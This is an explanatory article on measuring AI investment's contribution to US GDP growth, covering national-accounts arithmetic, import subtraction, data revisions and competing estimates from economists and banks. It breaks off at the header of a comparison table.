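# AI's contribution to US growth and productivity, and the claim that the economy would stagnate without it

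## What does it mean to say that AI accounts for part of economic growth?

In Apollo's *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth* (November 2026), Torsten Slok, the investment firm's chief economist, credited AI spending with about 65% of recent US economic growth. The same month, the bank Goldman Sachs forecast that AI spending would directly add only 0.2 percentage points to US growth in 2027, or 0.6 counting semiconductors, according to Reuters' *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026).

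The two figures can both be arithmetically correct because they measure different things. Slok's is a share of past growth, while Goldman's is a number of percentage points of growth in a year still to come and excludes equipment that American firms buy from abroad. Both depend on how statisticians calculate gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of the size of an economy.

### How AI spending enters GDP

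GDP is the market value of all the final goods and services that an economy produces in a given period. "Final" means that the good goes to its last user, and not to another firm that uses it up in making something else. The most common way to measure GDP is to add up spending, which the St. Louis Fed's *How Do Imports Affect GDP?* (2018), a teaching essay from a regional branch of the US central bank, writes as an identity:

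GDP = C + I + G + (X − M)

C is consumption by households. I is private investment, which includes machines, software, buildings, new homes and additions to inventories. G is government purchases, X is exports and M is imports. In mid-2018, consumption was about two thirds of US GDP and investment was a little under a fifth.

AI is part of each of these terms. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), a study by economists at the Bank of Italy, gives some examples. A person's ChatGPT subscription is consumption. When OpenAI trains a new model on Amazon's cloud, the spending counts as investment because the accounts include research and development in that category. When the Defense Department runs its models on Microsoft's cloud, that is government spending, and a foreign firm's use of a Google data center in the United States is an export. But if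 a car maker pays for AI to run its production line, the payment does not appear directly in GDP, because the AI is an input to the car.

Most claims about AI and growth concern the investment component of GDP. The national accounts have no category for AI, so economists use spending on computers, software, data centers and their power supply as a stand-in. Some of that spending, such as the purchase of a new payroll program, has little to do with AI.

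Statisticians subtract imports when calculating GDP because spending on them is already counted elsewhere, such as in consumption. The subtraction is often misread as meaning that buying from abroad shrinks the economy. The St. Louis Fed's essay uses a car as an example. When a household buys a $30,000 car from a foreign factory, statisticians add $30,000 to consumption and subtract $30,000 for imports. GDP does not change, because nobody in the United States made the car. If an American factory builds the car with $10,000 of foreign parts, GDP rises by $20,000.

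Servers work the same way. Suppose an American company pays $1 million for a rack of servers from a foreign assembler and another $100,000 to local electricians who install it. Investment rises by $1.1 million, imports rise by $1 million, and GDP rises by $100,000.

Statisticians subtract imports from GDP to offset purchases of the same goods that they have added, or should have added, elsewhere in the calculation. The imports don't reduce American output, though news reports often treat the subtraction as a loss. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, wrote that net exports "weighed on growth" in the third quarter of 2026 as imports of computer chips and other AI-related goods surged. The subtraction does affect how much growth can be attributed to AI investment. The gross contribution of AI investment to growth is the figure before subtracting imported equipment,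 and its net contribution is the figure after. The economist James Hamilton wrote in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) that AI investment made a big contribution in the same quarter, but a more modest one net of imports.

### Real growth and annual rates

GDP in dollars can rise because people produce more or because prices go up. Economists mostly care about the first, so they remove price changes and call the result real GDP. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, gives an example in *Estimating Methods* (2023), part of its handbook. Shoppers buy 10 apples at 20 cents each in the first year, for $2, and 20 apples at 25 cents each in the second, for $5. Spending rises by 150%. At the first year's price, the second year's apples would have cost $4, so real spending rises by 100%, the same as the increase in the number of apples.

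With more than one fruit, measured growth depends on which year's prices the statistician uses. The handbook adds oranges, whose price rises and sales fall. Total fruit then grows by 20% at the first year's prices and by about 6% at the second year's. BEA takes the geometric mean of the two, which gives 12.7%. The choice of year matters mainly because prices don't all move together, as with computers and haircuts. BEA also tries to hold quality constant, so a more powerful machine sold for the same amount counts as a price cut and therefore as more real investment.

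In the third quarter of 2026, US GDP grew by 6.2% in current dollars but by 4.3% in real terms, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

Both of those are annualized rates, which show how much the economy would grow if it kept up the quarter's pace for a full year, with compounding. In an example from BEA's handbook, an item goes from $100 to $105 in one quarter. That is a 5% rise in three months, or 21.6% at an annual rate, calculated as (105/100)⁴ − 1. Growth of 4.3% at an annual rate therefore means the economy was only about 1.1% bigger than three months earlier.

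Annualizing quarterly growth magnifies its fluctuations. A chart by Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, shows US growth of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second, 0.2% in the fourth and 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026. The average since 1947 is 3.1%. First estimates are also rough. Less than a month earlier, BEA had estimated growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.4%, and it raised the figure mainly because investment and consumer spending turned out stronger.

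### What one kind of spending contributes

To say how much of GDP growth comes from one component, statisticians multiply its size by its speed:

contribution to growth ≈ share of GDP × growth rate of the component

A component's contribution to GDP growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its own growth rate. An item that makes up 1% of GDP and grows by 40% in a year adds 0.4 percentage points, as does an item that makes up 20% of GDP and grows by 2%. BEA's exact formula is longer because it values the change in quantity at a mix of old and new prices. The contributions of all the components add up to GDP growth, with imports subtracted.

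Size can make up for speed. In the first quarter of 2025, Carpinelli and colleagues report, investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 104% and software investment at 19%. Yet computers added 2.8 points to the growth of private fixed investment and software 2.4, because American firms were spending roughly three times as much on software. (These are points of investment growth. Investment is less than a fifth of GDP, so the same spending adds far fewer points to GDP growth, and anyone quoting such a number has to say which total it belongs to.)

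Shares of GDP can also mislead if they are calculated from inflation-adjusted dollars. BEA warns that these dollar levels overstate how much goods with fast-falling prices, such as computers, matter to growth. It recommends using shares in current dollars.

A component's share of growth is its contribution divided by total growth. Headlines tend to report this share, which is much less stable than the contribution itself. If AI investment adds exactly 1 percentage point to growth, its share is 23% in a quarter when GDP grows 4.3%, but 500% in a quarter when GDP grows 0.2%. The share can exceed 100% because other components can be negative; in the second quarter, they together subtracted 0.8 points from growth. A very high share may therefore come from a weak economy as easily as from a strong AI sector.

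### Spending has to rise to add to growth

Since the formula uses the growth rate of spending, a high but steady level of spending adds nothing to GDP growth. In the invented economy below, AI spending rises, levels off and then falls, while the rest of GDP grows by $200 billion every year. The example has no imports or inflation.

| Year | AI spending ($bn) | Rest of GDP ($bn) | GDP growth | AI's contribution (points) |
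|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 9,900 | – | – |
| 2 | 200 | 10,100 | 3.0% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 300 | 10,300 | 2.9% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 300 | 10,500 | 1.9% | 0.0 |
| 5 | 200 | 10,700 | 0.9% | −0.9 |

In year 4, this economy spends three times as much on AI as in year 1, but AI contributes nothing to growth. In year 5, it still spends twice as much as in year 1, but AI reduces growth.

A high level of AI spending therefore doesn't necessarily mean a large contribution to growth, which depends on how much the spending increases. Goldman expects annualized US spending on AI hardware and intellectual property to reach $1.4 trillion by the end of 2027, nearly 4% of the economy, Reuters reported. That 4% isn't comparable to an economic growth rate of 2% or 3%, because it measures total spending rather than the change in spending. Goldman also expects global AI investment to rise from $1.1 trillion in 2026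 to $1.8 trillion in 2027, with the largest year-on-year change relative to GDP in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026). If that is right, the direct contribution to growth will start to shrink after mid-2027 even if spending keeps rising.

### Three different questions

GDP growth also differs from growth in labor productivity, which is output per hour worked. Suppose a builder hires people who had no job to build a data center. GDP rises by the value of their work, and total hours worked rise too. If the new workers produce about as much per hour as everyone else, productivity stays about the same. Building a stadium would affect GDP and productivity in the same way. Using AI raises productivity when it helps people get more done in an hour. Carpinelli and colleagues expect that gain to come later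 than the spending, because firms first have to adapt and redesign how they work.

Slok seems to believe both that AI investment has driven growth and that most of the firms using AI have little to show for it yet, and the two views are compatible. EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) notes that he called AI investment a leading driver of growth and had earlier remarked on limited productivity gains. Apollo's own newsletter went further in *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector*, which put the financial payoff for companies outside tech at zero. This is only indirect evidence on productivity, because financial payoff concerns profits rather than output per hour.

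Popular claims about AI and growth tend to run three questions together:

- How much does AI spending add in the accounts? The contribution formula answers this, given a decision about what counts as AI and how much of it is foreign-made.
- How much would the economy have grown without AI? This calls for a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened had one thing been different and everything else been free to adjust.
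- Does AI make work more productive? The answer depends on what people do with the technology, and much of it may come years after the spending.

The economist Laurence Kotlikoff (2026), in *Torsten Slok Is Cautiously Bullish On AI*, called AI "essentially the only deal driving U.S. economic growth". Kotlikoff was measuring by AI's contribution to investment and by the rise in the stock market, so as far as GDP goes, the remark is about accounting. It doesn't establish the counterfactual claim that there would have been no growth without AI, though most readers will take it that way, because the workers, money and materials that went into data centers could have been used elsewhere. Home building fell at a 3.3% annual rate in the third quarter of 2026, by the first estimate, and Rainey's explanation was that data centers had squeezed it out. If so, the US would have built more houses without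 the AI boom, and subtracting AI investment from GDP growth while leaving housing unchanged understates how much the economy would have grown.

The three answers can be far apart, as they are in an invented country whose GDP is $1,000 billion and grows by $20 billion in a year, or 2%. Spending on data centers, all of it on local products, doubles from $10 billion to $20 billion. In the national accounts, AI contributes 1 percentage point, half of all growth. But $7 billion of the extra $10 billion paid for builders, steel and loans that would otherwise have produced houses and factories. The other $3 billion came from people working longer hours because of AI. Without AI, the country would therefore have grown by 1.7%, only 0.3 points less. AI has not changed productivity, because the data centers have not opened yet and the extra hours produced the same amount per hour as the rest.

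Five years later, the country still spends $20 billion a year on data centers. That is no more than the year before, so AI investment now contributes nothing to growth. But offices that use the data centers work faster, which raises output per hour across the economy by half a percent that year. Without AI, growth would have been about half a percentage point lower. Someone who looked only at the investment figures would have overestimated AI's importance in the first year and missed it entirely in the later one.

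## Where does the claim that the economy would stall without AI come from?

On September 27, 2025, the Harvard economist Jason Furman posted on X that business investment in information processing equipment and software made up 4% of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of GDP growth. He calculated that the rest of the economy grew at an annual rate of 0.1%. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported the post ten days later, and articles and speeches have repeated the numbers since.

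Furman had added up components of GDP, and he immediately warned that the result did not show how much the economy would have grown without AI. He wrote that it would probably still have grown, because "absent the AI boom we would probably have lower interest rates" and cheaper electricity, which would have let other industries grow faster. His very rough guess was that this growth could have made up for about half of what AI added.

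Furman's two categories are also only a stand-in for AI, and they leave out data center buildings, which the national accounts record as structures. But Lichtenberg's headline was about data centers, and most people who repeated the 92% figure attributed all of it to AI.

### How the share became a cause

Before Furman, some analysts had described what growth would have been without AI. In August 2025, Samuel Tombs and Oliver Allen of the consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics estimated that GDP would have grown at an annual rate of 0.6% in the first half of the year "were it not for AI-related spending", instead of the reported 1.1%, according to Fortune (2025). Their wording describes a world without AI, but they apparently only subtracted the half point that AI spending had added to growth. The same month, Fortune (2025) reported an estimate by Renaissance Macro Research that AI spending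 had, for the first time, added more to growth so far that year than all consumer spending. Renaissance defined AI spending as information processing equipment plus software, the two categories that Furman would later use.

By the end of September, stronger wording was common. Carpinelli and colleagues collected several examples. The economist Paul Krugman wrote that the AI boom was "driving most, possibly all, of the economy's recent growth". J.P. Morgan credited AI-related capital spending with 1.1 percentage points of growth and said it was outpacing the American consumer. Deutsche Bank wrote in a newsletter that AI machines were "saving the US economy right now". The word "saving" implies that the economy would have done worse without AI, which "driving" need not imply because it can refer to a sum in the national accounts.

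Some accounts of Furman's work soon left out his disclaimer. In November, the Catalan newspaper Ara (2025) said a study by Furman had found that the US economy would barely have grown in the first half of 2025 without the data centers, which is the inference he had warned against. The article also gave the share of growth as 98% at the top and 92% further down.

The 92% figure was still being repeated after growth in technology investment had slowed. In April 2026, the magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond published *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells 2026), whose summary attributes nearly 92% of growth in the first half of 2025 to "AI investments" and calls that half-year the most recent period with data. But a paper by Carpinelli and colleagues, dated January 2026, had already analyzed the third quarter of 2025. By that quarter, growth in information technology investment had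 slowed sharply, to an annual rate of 5%. This investment makes up about 4% of GDP, so it added at most a few tenths of a percentage point to GDP growth, then estimated at 4.3%. Technology's share of growth had therefore fallen from 92% in the first half of the year to well under 10% in the third quarter.

### The claim in Washington

President Trump used a mild version of the argument against state regulation. On November 18, 2025, he wrote on Truth Social that investment in AI was helping to make the US economy the "HOTTEST" in the world and that overregulation by the states threatened "this Growth Engine" (Washington Examiner, *Trump bemoans ‘woke AI’ in urging ‘one federal standard’ for technology*, 2025). The following month he signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary to withhold some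 broadband funding from states whose laws conflict with national AI policy. The White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), quotes the post in support of it.

Trump's argument assumes that state laws would deter a large amount of AI investment. He did not claim that growth would stop without AI. The fact sheet mentions compliance costs and more than 1,000 state bills, but gives no estimate of how much investment they would prevent. Gizmodo's *AI Added ‘Basically Zero’ to US Economic Growth Last Year* lists Furman's 92% figure among the analyses by prominent economists that lent credibility to the idea that AI was driving growth.

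In November 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession and that "we can't afford to go backwards", according to Asianet Newsable. When some readers took this as a call to bail out AI companies, he replied that he opposed bailouts and saw no need for one.

Sacks was citing a Wall Street Journal article, *How the U.S. economy became hooked on AI spending* (Putzier, 2025), which was fairly careful. It said that AI investment "might have accounted for" as much as half of growth in the first half of 2025 and that a reversal could raise the risk of recession. Its strongest claim came from Peter Berezin of BCA Research, who thought that, but for AI, a recession could well have started by then.

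Asianet Newsable misreported half of GDP growth as half of GDP, which would make AI investment more than ten times as large as it was. The Indian newspaper Mint's reprint of Putzier's article puts $344 billion of spending by four technology companies at 11% of GDP, but the correct figure is about 1.1%. These errors and Ara's mistaken 98% all exaggerate AI's importance.

Sacks made his strongest claim on May 3, 2026, a few weeks after leaving the adviser's post, when he wrote that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". His evidence was that AI had accounted for 75% of growth in the first quarter. *Trump’s former AI czar says the quiet part out loud* (Bove, 2026) gives figures that produce about the same share. Information processing equipment, software, and research and development together contributed 1.52 percentage points of the 2% growth in GDP. This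 calculation counts all business research as AI, including research into new drugs.

In the same post, Sacks said that AI capital spending would be a "tailwind to GDP growth" of about 2.5% in 2026 and over 3% in 2027, citing Morgan Stanley. *AI Spending Surge Could Add 3% To US GDP* (Suresh, 2026) reports the bank's underlying forecast that five large technology companies would spend $805 billion in 2026, nearly double the year before, and $1.1 trillion in 2027. US GDP is roughly $32 trillion, so these amounts are about 2.5% and a little over 3% of GDP. Sacks therefore seems to have mistaken the level of spending for its contribution to growth. That contribution depends on the increase in spending, which was about $400 billion for 2026, or a little over 1% of GDP, and the companies spend part of that abroad.

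Sacks also thought such figures understate AI's contribution, because they cover only five companies and count the building of what he called "token factories" but not what the factories produce, such as software that makes other firms more productive. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that AI models read and write.) He may be right, but this is a prediction about productivity, and the 75% figure isn't evidence for it.

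### Adding up the shares

The claim that technology accounted for 92% of growth does not mean that 8% was left for everything else, as the figures for the first half of 2025 show.

When Furman did his calculation, official figures showed GDP shrinking at an annual rate of 0.6% in the first quarter and growing at 3.8% in the second, an average of 1.6%. Carpinelli and colleagues report that consumer spending added 0.4 percentage points in the first quarter and 1.7 in the second. That averages 1.05 points, or about 66% of growth. Technology's 92% share is about 1.5 points. By this arithmetic, technology and consumer spending together account for 158% of growth.

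| First half of 2025 | Contribution (points) | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Technology investment | 1.5 | 92% |
| Consumer spending | 1.05 | 66% |
| Everything else, including trade | −0.9 | −58% |
| GDP growth | 1.6 | 100% |

The shares add up to 100% only because everything else subtracted 0.9 points. A newspaper could have used the same table to report that the economy would have grown by only about half a percent without consumers, or by 2.5% without the decline in everything else. These statements are as sound as the one about technology, but none of them describes what would have happened if households had saved more or companies had bought fewer servers.

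The same is true of employment figures. Bove notes that the United States gained only 156,000 jobs in 2025 and would have lost jobs if health care had not hired about 375,000 people. Health care's share of job growth was therefore 240%. That doesn't mean all those people would have been unemployed if health care employers had stopped hiring.

Shares of growth above 100% are common when imports surge. The first estimate of growth in the third quarter of 2026 was 3.4%. Consumer spending added 2.5 percentage points and trade subtracted 3.3, according to Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter*. The components other than trade therefore added 6.7 points, almost twice the total.

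The 92% figure also seems too high even as accounting. Carpinelli and colleagues estimated that technology investment grew at an annual rate of 36% in the first quarter of 2025 and 20% in the second. Multiplying the average by technology investment's 4% share of GDP gives a contribution of about 1.1 points, or 70% of growth. The research firm Evercore ISI also arrived at 70% before subtracting imports. J.P. Morgan estimated 1.1 points, and Barclays, which Putzier cites, estimated around 1 point for software, computers and data centers. Furman may have reached 92% by subtracting technology from GDP in inflation-adjusted dollars, which exaggerates the weight of goods with fast-falling prices. At 1.1 points, technology investment contributed barely more to growth than consumer spending did.

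### A moving denominator

Technology's share of growth also changes with total growth, which statisticians keep revising. The table below holds technology's contribution at 1.5 percentage points, close to both Furman's figure for early 2025 and Bove's for early 2026.

| Period and estimate | GDP growth | 1.5 points as a share |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025, as of August 2025 | 1.1% | 136% |
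| First half of 2025, as of late September 2025 | 1.6% | 94% |
| First half of 2025, as of November 2026 | 2.0% | 75% |
| First quarter of 2026, first estimate | 2.0% | 75% |
| First quarter of 2026, second estimate | 1.6% | 94% |
| First quarter of 2026, third estimate | 2.1% | 71% |
| First quarter of 2026, after annual update | 2.5% | 60% |
| Third quarter of 2026, first estimate | 3.4% | 44% |
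| Third quarter of 2026, second estimate | 4.3% | 35% |

In 2026, commentators could have found the most alarming growth figure in late May or June, after BEA had cut its first-quarter estimate to 1.6%.

Furman's figures are also out of date because the data have been revised. Every September, BEA revises several years of its accounts to include better data. The 2026 update covered every quarter from the start of 2021 to the start of 2026, according to BEA's *Information on 2026 Annual Updates to the National, Industry, State, and County*. Brown's charts published since then show growth of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025 and 4% in the second, so the economy never shrank that year, and the half-year average is about 2% instead of 1.6%. BEA may have revised technology investment too, but if technology still contributed 1.5 points, it accounted for 75% of growth, and the rest of the economy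 added half a point instead of almost nothing.

Sacks's 75% also relied on a growth estimate that was later revised. BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) raised growth in the first quarter of 2026 to 2.5%, which would lower his share to about 61% if the contribution stayed at 1.52 points.

A share of growth is meaningless in a quarter when GDP shrinks. In the first quarter of 2025, GDP fell by 0.6%, according to the figures Furman had. If technology added 1 percentage point that quarter, its share of growth was minus 167%, as though it had held the economy back.

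### An unusual boom

People who made the strong claim were nonetheless reacting to the remarkable fact that a category worth 4% of GDP added a full percentage point to growth. Carpinelli and colleagues compared investment in information technology across several decades, in current dollars, and found no quarter comparable to the first quarter of 2025 since IBM launched its personal computer in the 1980s.

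Meanwhile, all other private fixed investment, taken together, shrank in each of the first three quarters of 2025. Total private fixed investment, which includes houses as well as business equipment and buildings, grew by 7.1% in the first quarter, with technology contributing 7.6 percentage points. It grew by 4.4% in the second quarter, with technology contributing 4.5 points, and by 1.0% in the third, with technology contributing 1.3. The pattern was similar in the first quarter of 2026, when, by Bove's figures, technology and research added 1.52 points to economic growth, slightly more than the 1.48 points from business investment as a whole.

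According to Putzier, Deutsche Bank calculated that business investment outside AI-related categories had been mostly flat since 2019. Stephen Juneau, an economist at Bank of America, called AI "the only source of investment right now". Hiring had also slowed. An economist who looked only at investment and jobs in 2025 had good reason to worry about what would happen if AI spending stopped.

### The argument step by step

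Few people have set out the stagnation argument in full, though Sacks's post in May comes close. It runs as follows:

1. AI investment supplied most of US growth.
2. Without that investment, nothing would have taken its place.
3. So the economy would hardly have grown.
4. So slowing AI down would bring the economy to a halt.

National accounts can test only the claim that AI supplied most of growth, and they support it for some quarters and some definitions. If imports are not subtracted, technology investment supplied most of growth in the first half of 2025, and probably also in the first quarter of 2026 if all research and development counts as AI. After subtracting imported equipment, Carpinelli and colleagues find a share of about 20% for the first nine months of 2025, while Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, put AI's contribution for the whole year at "basically zero",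 as Gizmodo reports. Federal Reserve economists estimated that AI added about 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% growth in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios. That share, 35%, is less than half of what Sacks claimed for the same quarter. In August, the Wall Street Journal put the share at about a third, as PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* reports. Apollo's 65%, from November, is at the high end of recent estimates.

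The argument depends most on the assumption that nothing would have replaced AI investment, which people who repeat the 92% figure rarely defend. Furman rejected that assumption in his original post, and the fall in home building that Rainey blamed on data centers also counts against it. The weakness of other business investment is harder to interpret. AI may have crowded it out, so that it would have been stronger without the boom. Or companies may have had few other projects worth paying for, and little would have filled the gap. Deutsche Bank found that this other investment has been flat since 2019, which gives some support to the second explanation, because AI spending was too small in the first few years to crowd out much.

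Even if nothing had replaced the investment, the revised figures don't imply near-zero growth. Subtracting 1.5 points leaves growth of about 0.5% in the first half of 2025 and 1% in the first quarter of 2026. Both rates are weak but positive, and both rest on the larger estimates of technology's contribution. The third quarter of 2025 fits the claim even less well. Growth in technology investment slowed from about 20% to 5%, yet GDP grew by more than 4%, with consumer spending contributing 2.4 points.

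The last step switches from a boom that never happened to one that ends. If companies had never started building data centers, workers and money would have had years to find other uses. If companies suddenly stopped, the adjustment would be abrupt, and AI would subtract from growth rather than just stop adding to it. If technology investment worth 4% of GDP fell by a quarter within a year, growth would be about 1 percentage point lower, or less after allowing for imported equipment. Falling share prices would add to the damage, because households that own AI stocks would probably spend less. The Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* considers this wealth effect even more important than the investment itself.

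Sacks's warning of November 2025, that a reversal would risk a recession, is therefore much easier to defend than his statement of May 2026. The collapse of an investment boom can cause a recession even in a country that would have grown well without the boom. But "stopping progress in AI" need not cause investment to collapse, because companies could keep building data centers to run the models they already have. A state law that requires safety reports or restricts chatbots for children is even less like a collapse in investment, and anyone who cites the growth figures against such a law would need to show how much spending it would prevent.

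## How much of the AI spending counts as American output?

Suppose an American company pays $100 for a server, and $80 of that goes to a foreign manufacturer. The other $20 goes to the American firms that deliver and install it. In the national accounts, investment rises by $100, imports rise by $80 and GDP rises by $20.

To measure how much the economy grew apart from AI, an analyst should therefore subtract $20. If GDP grew by $50 in the year the company bought the server, everything else grew by $30. An analyst who subtracts the whole $100 will wrongly conclude that everything else shrank by $50. That result is $80 too low because it removes the whole investment but keeps the $80 deduction for imports that was there to offset it. The error grows as companies buy more foreign servers.

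Furman's 92% for early 2025 has this problem because he removed technology investment but left the imports in. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that technology investment, after subtracting imported technology, added almost 0.3 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.6 in the second. GDP growth averaged 1.6% in the figures available at the time, so the rest of the economy grew at a little over 1% rather than Furman's 0.1%. Furman himself has since written in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that the buildout alone has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment comes from abroad.

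### Where the equipment comes from

American companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design most AI chips, but most of the manufacturing happens abroad. Carpinelli and colleagues write that TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea make most of the chips, though some plants in the United States have begun production with government subsidies. Firms such as Dell and Supermicro then build the chips into servers in Asia, Mexico and the United States. American imports of servers, largely from Mexico and Vietnam, were worth almost twice as much in the first nine months of 2025 as in the same period a year earlier.

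A data center also needs a building, electricity and cooling, and more of that money stays in the country. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack with 72 of Nvidia's AI chips costs about $4.5 million to deploy, and that the rack itself accounts for roughly two thirds of that. So even if every rack came from abroad, up to a third of the cost could be American output. The real amount is smaller, because the $4.5 million includes land, which doesn't count as output, and some foreign cooling and electrical equipment.

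Michael Waugh, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, tried to measure all of this trade. As Horwich explains in *Much more than microchips* (2026), Waugh had a language model sort more than 18,000 product codes by relevance to AI infrastructure. The model rated 645 of them highly relevant, including goods such as refined copper that a list of computer products would leave out. Waugh reports in *Trade in AI-Related Products* (2026) that these products made up 23% of US imports in 2025. Imports of them had grown 73% since 2023, while other imports had grown 3%. Some of the copper must have gone into houses and cars, so 23% is a high estimate of AI's share.

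Computing hardware makes up only about half of these imports, according to Axios' *The AI boom's hidden cost* (2026). The rest is electrical, networking and cooling equipment. Mexico makes much of that equipment, which is why Mexico and Taiwan each supply about a quarter of the imports, even though Taiwan dominates advanced chips.

Most of these goods escaped the tariffs that President Trump imposed in 2025. Waugh calculates that exemptions covered about 69% of AI-related imports and that the average tariff on them was 4.5%, compared with 12.1% on other goods. *The AI Boom Is Being Fueled by Imports—and Free Trade* (Lincicome, Carrillo Obregon and Smitson, 2026) found that a narrower group of goods, servers and other data center inputs, was entering the US almost entirely free of tariffs.

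The largest exemption is for computers and their parts. In autumn 2025 it covered $34 billion of imports a month, according to Apricitas' *The Tariff Exemption Behind the AI Boom*, an article in an economics newsletter. Without it, importers would by then have paid an extra $8.9 billion in tariffs that year at the 10% baseline rate, or about $19 billion at country-specific rates. Much of the equipment that supplies data centers with power was not exempt. Transformers, batteries and switches faced substantial tariffs, and copper wiring faced a 50% tariff. The exemption probably increases the foreign share of AI spending, because it lowers the price of computing equipment, which is mostly imported.

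### How Federal Reserve economists calculate the net contribution

Three economists at the Federal Reserve Board have published a method that anyone can repeat with public data. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, proceed roughly as follows:

1. They take four kinds of investment: software, data center buildings, power facilities, and computers with their peripheral equipment.
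2. They calculate each one's contribution with the usual formula, using its share of GDP in the previous quarter and four times its real growth during the quarter. If software is 2.5% of GDP and grows by 3% in a quarter, it contributes 0.3 percentage points.
3. They make the same calculation for exports and imports of computers, peripherals and parts, and subtract the imports.
4. They reduce these trade figures, because some imported computers go to households and were never part of investment.

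The full formula also corrects for compounding, but the correction is tiny. In a quarter when GDP grows at 4.3%, it adds about 0.003 points to the contribution of a component that makes up 4% of GDP.

The last step needs more explanation. The national accounts don't show whether a company or a household bought an imported computer, so Soto and colleagues use a ratio from trade as a whole:

weight = capital goods ÷ (capital goods + consumer goods)

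Capital goods are goods, such as machines, that firms use to produce other things. The ratio leaves out cars and food. If a country imports $600 billion of capital goods and $400 billion of consumer goods, the weight is 60%, so the economists subtract only 60% of what they otherwise would for computer imports.

This is a crude assumption, and the results depend on it. Households buy imported laptops, but the recent surge has been in servers, which they don't buy. The method therefore probably subtracts too little when server imports are growing fast.

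According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*, AI-related investment added 0.75 percentage points to GDP growth in the fourth quarter of 2025, but net imports subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14. In the first quarter of 2026, it added 1.18 points and net imports subtracted 0.45, leaving 0.73. GDP growth that quarter was then estimated at 2.1%, so AI's share of it was 56% before imports and 35% after.

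In the first of these quarters, only 19 cents of each extra dollar of AI-related investment counted as American output, almost the same as in the example of the $100 server. In the next quarter, 62 cents did. American factories can't have tripled their share of the work in three months. Spending may have shifted toward software, most of which Americans write. Timing could also explain part of the change. If servers arrive in December and a company installs them in January, the method can subtract the imports in one quarter and add the investment in the next. The average of the two quarters, about 45 cents, is a better guide than either alone.

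The result depends heavily on the last step, which applies the 60% weight in the example. If that was the actual weight in the fourth quarter of 2025, then without it the subtraction would have been about 1 point instead of 0.61, and the net contribution of AI-related investment would have been negative. That would also be wrong, because buying a foreign server doesn't reduce American output. The subtraction would have included imported computers that had gone to households, into warehouses or into other products.

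Soto and colleagues acknowledge other limits of their method. Their category for power facilities includes electrical infrastructure unrelated to data centers, such as lines to factories. They leave out communications equipment because that category includes mobile phones and broadcasting equipment as well as data center networking gear. A calculation based on investment also can't capture any effect AI has on productivity.

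### The estimates compared

Estimates of AI's contribution to US growth usually depend most on whether the economist subtracts imports. Evercore ISI's estimate for the first half of 2025 fell from 70% to roughly 20% once the firm subtracted them, according to Carpinelli and colleagues.

Most of the high estimates don't subtract imports. Slok's 65% comes from dividing AI investment's contribution of 1.3 points by cumulative growth of roughly 2% over three quarters, and Apollo mentions no subtraction for imports. Rubinton and Patro's (2026) St. Louis Fed study, *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, also measured the contribution of investment categories, including all research and development, and found that they accounted for 39% of growth.

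The 39% figure fits the first three quarters of 2025 together much better than the third quarter alone. Growth averaged 2.5% over the three quarters, and 39% of that is about 1 point. Gizmodo says the figure refers to the third quarter, but this is hard to believe because GDP grew by 4.3% in that quarter, according to the estimate at the time. AI would have had to add about 1.7 points, and technology investment added a few tenths of a point at most.

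Carpinelli and colleagues found a net share of about 20% for the same nine months, which may be slightly high. Their quarterly contributions of almost 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 points average less than 0.4, which is closer to 15% of average growth. Pantheon Macroeconomics (2025) also estimated a net contribution of about 0.3 points for the first half of the year.

Goldman Sachs has the lowest figure for 2025. Jan Hatzius said the bank's figure was "basically zero" because much of the spending "adds to Taiwanese GDP, and it adds to Korean GDP", according to Tom's Guide's *AI contributed 'basically zero' to the US economy last year*. "Basically zero" may not mean exactly zero. In September 2025 the bank calculated that AI had added $45 billion to officially measured GDP since 2022, or about 0.1 percentage points of growth a year, Fortune (2025) reported. Goldman's own count of AI-related output was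 higher, about 0.3 points a year, because its analysts think the official data miss some of it.

James Knightley, an economist at the Dutch bank ING, is unusual in publishing estimates both before and after subtracting imports. Knightley's *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* examines growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026. Technology accounted for 50.2% of that growth by the broadest definition, 44% by a stricter one, and 36% after subtracting net imports. After allowing for technology spending unrelated to AI, Knightley put AI's share at about a third.

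The economist Menzie Chinn, by contrast, found almost no net contribution to growth in the third quarter of 2026. In *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026), Chinn compared investment in computers and software with imports of computers and semiconductors. The investment added about as much to growth as the imports subtracted.

| Estimate | Period | What counts as AI | Imports subtracted | Result |
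|---|---|---|---|---|
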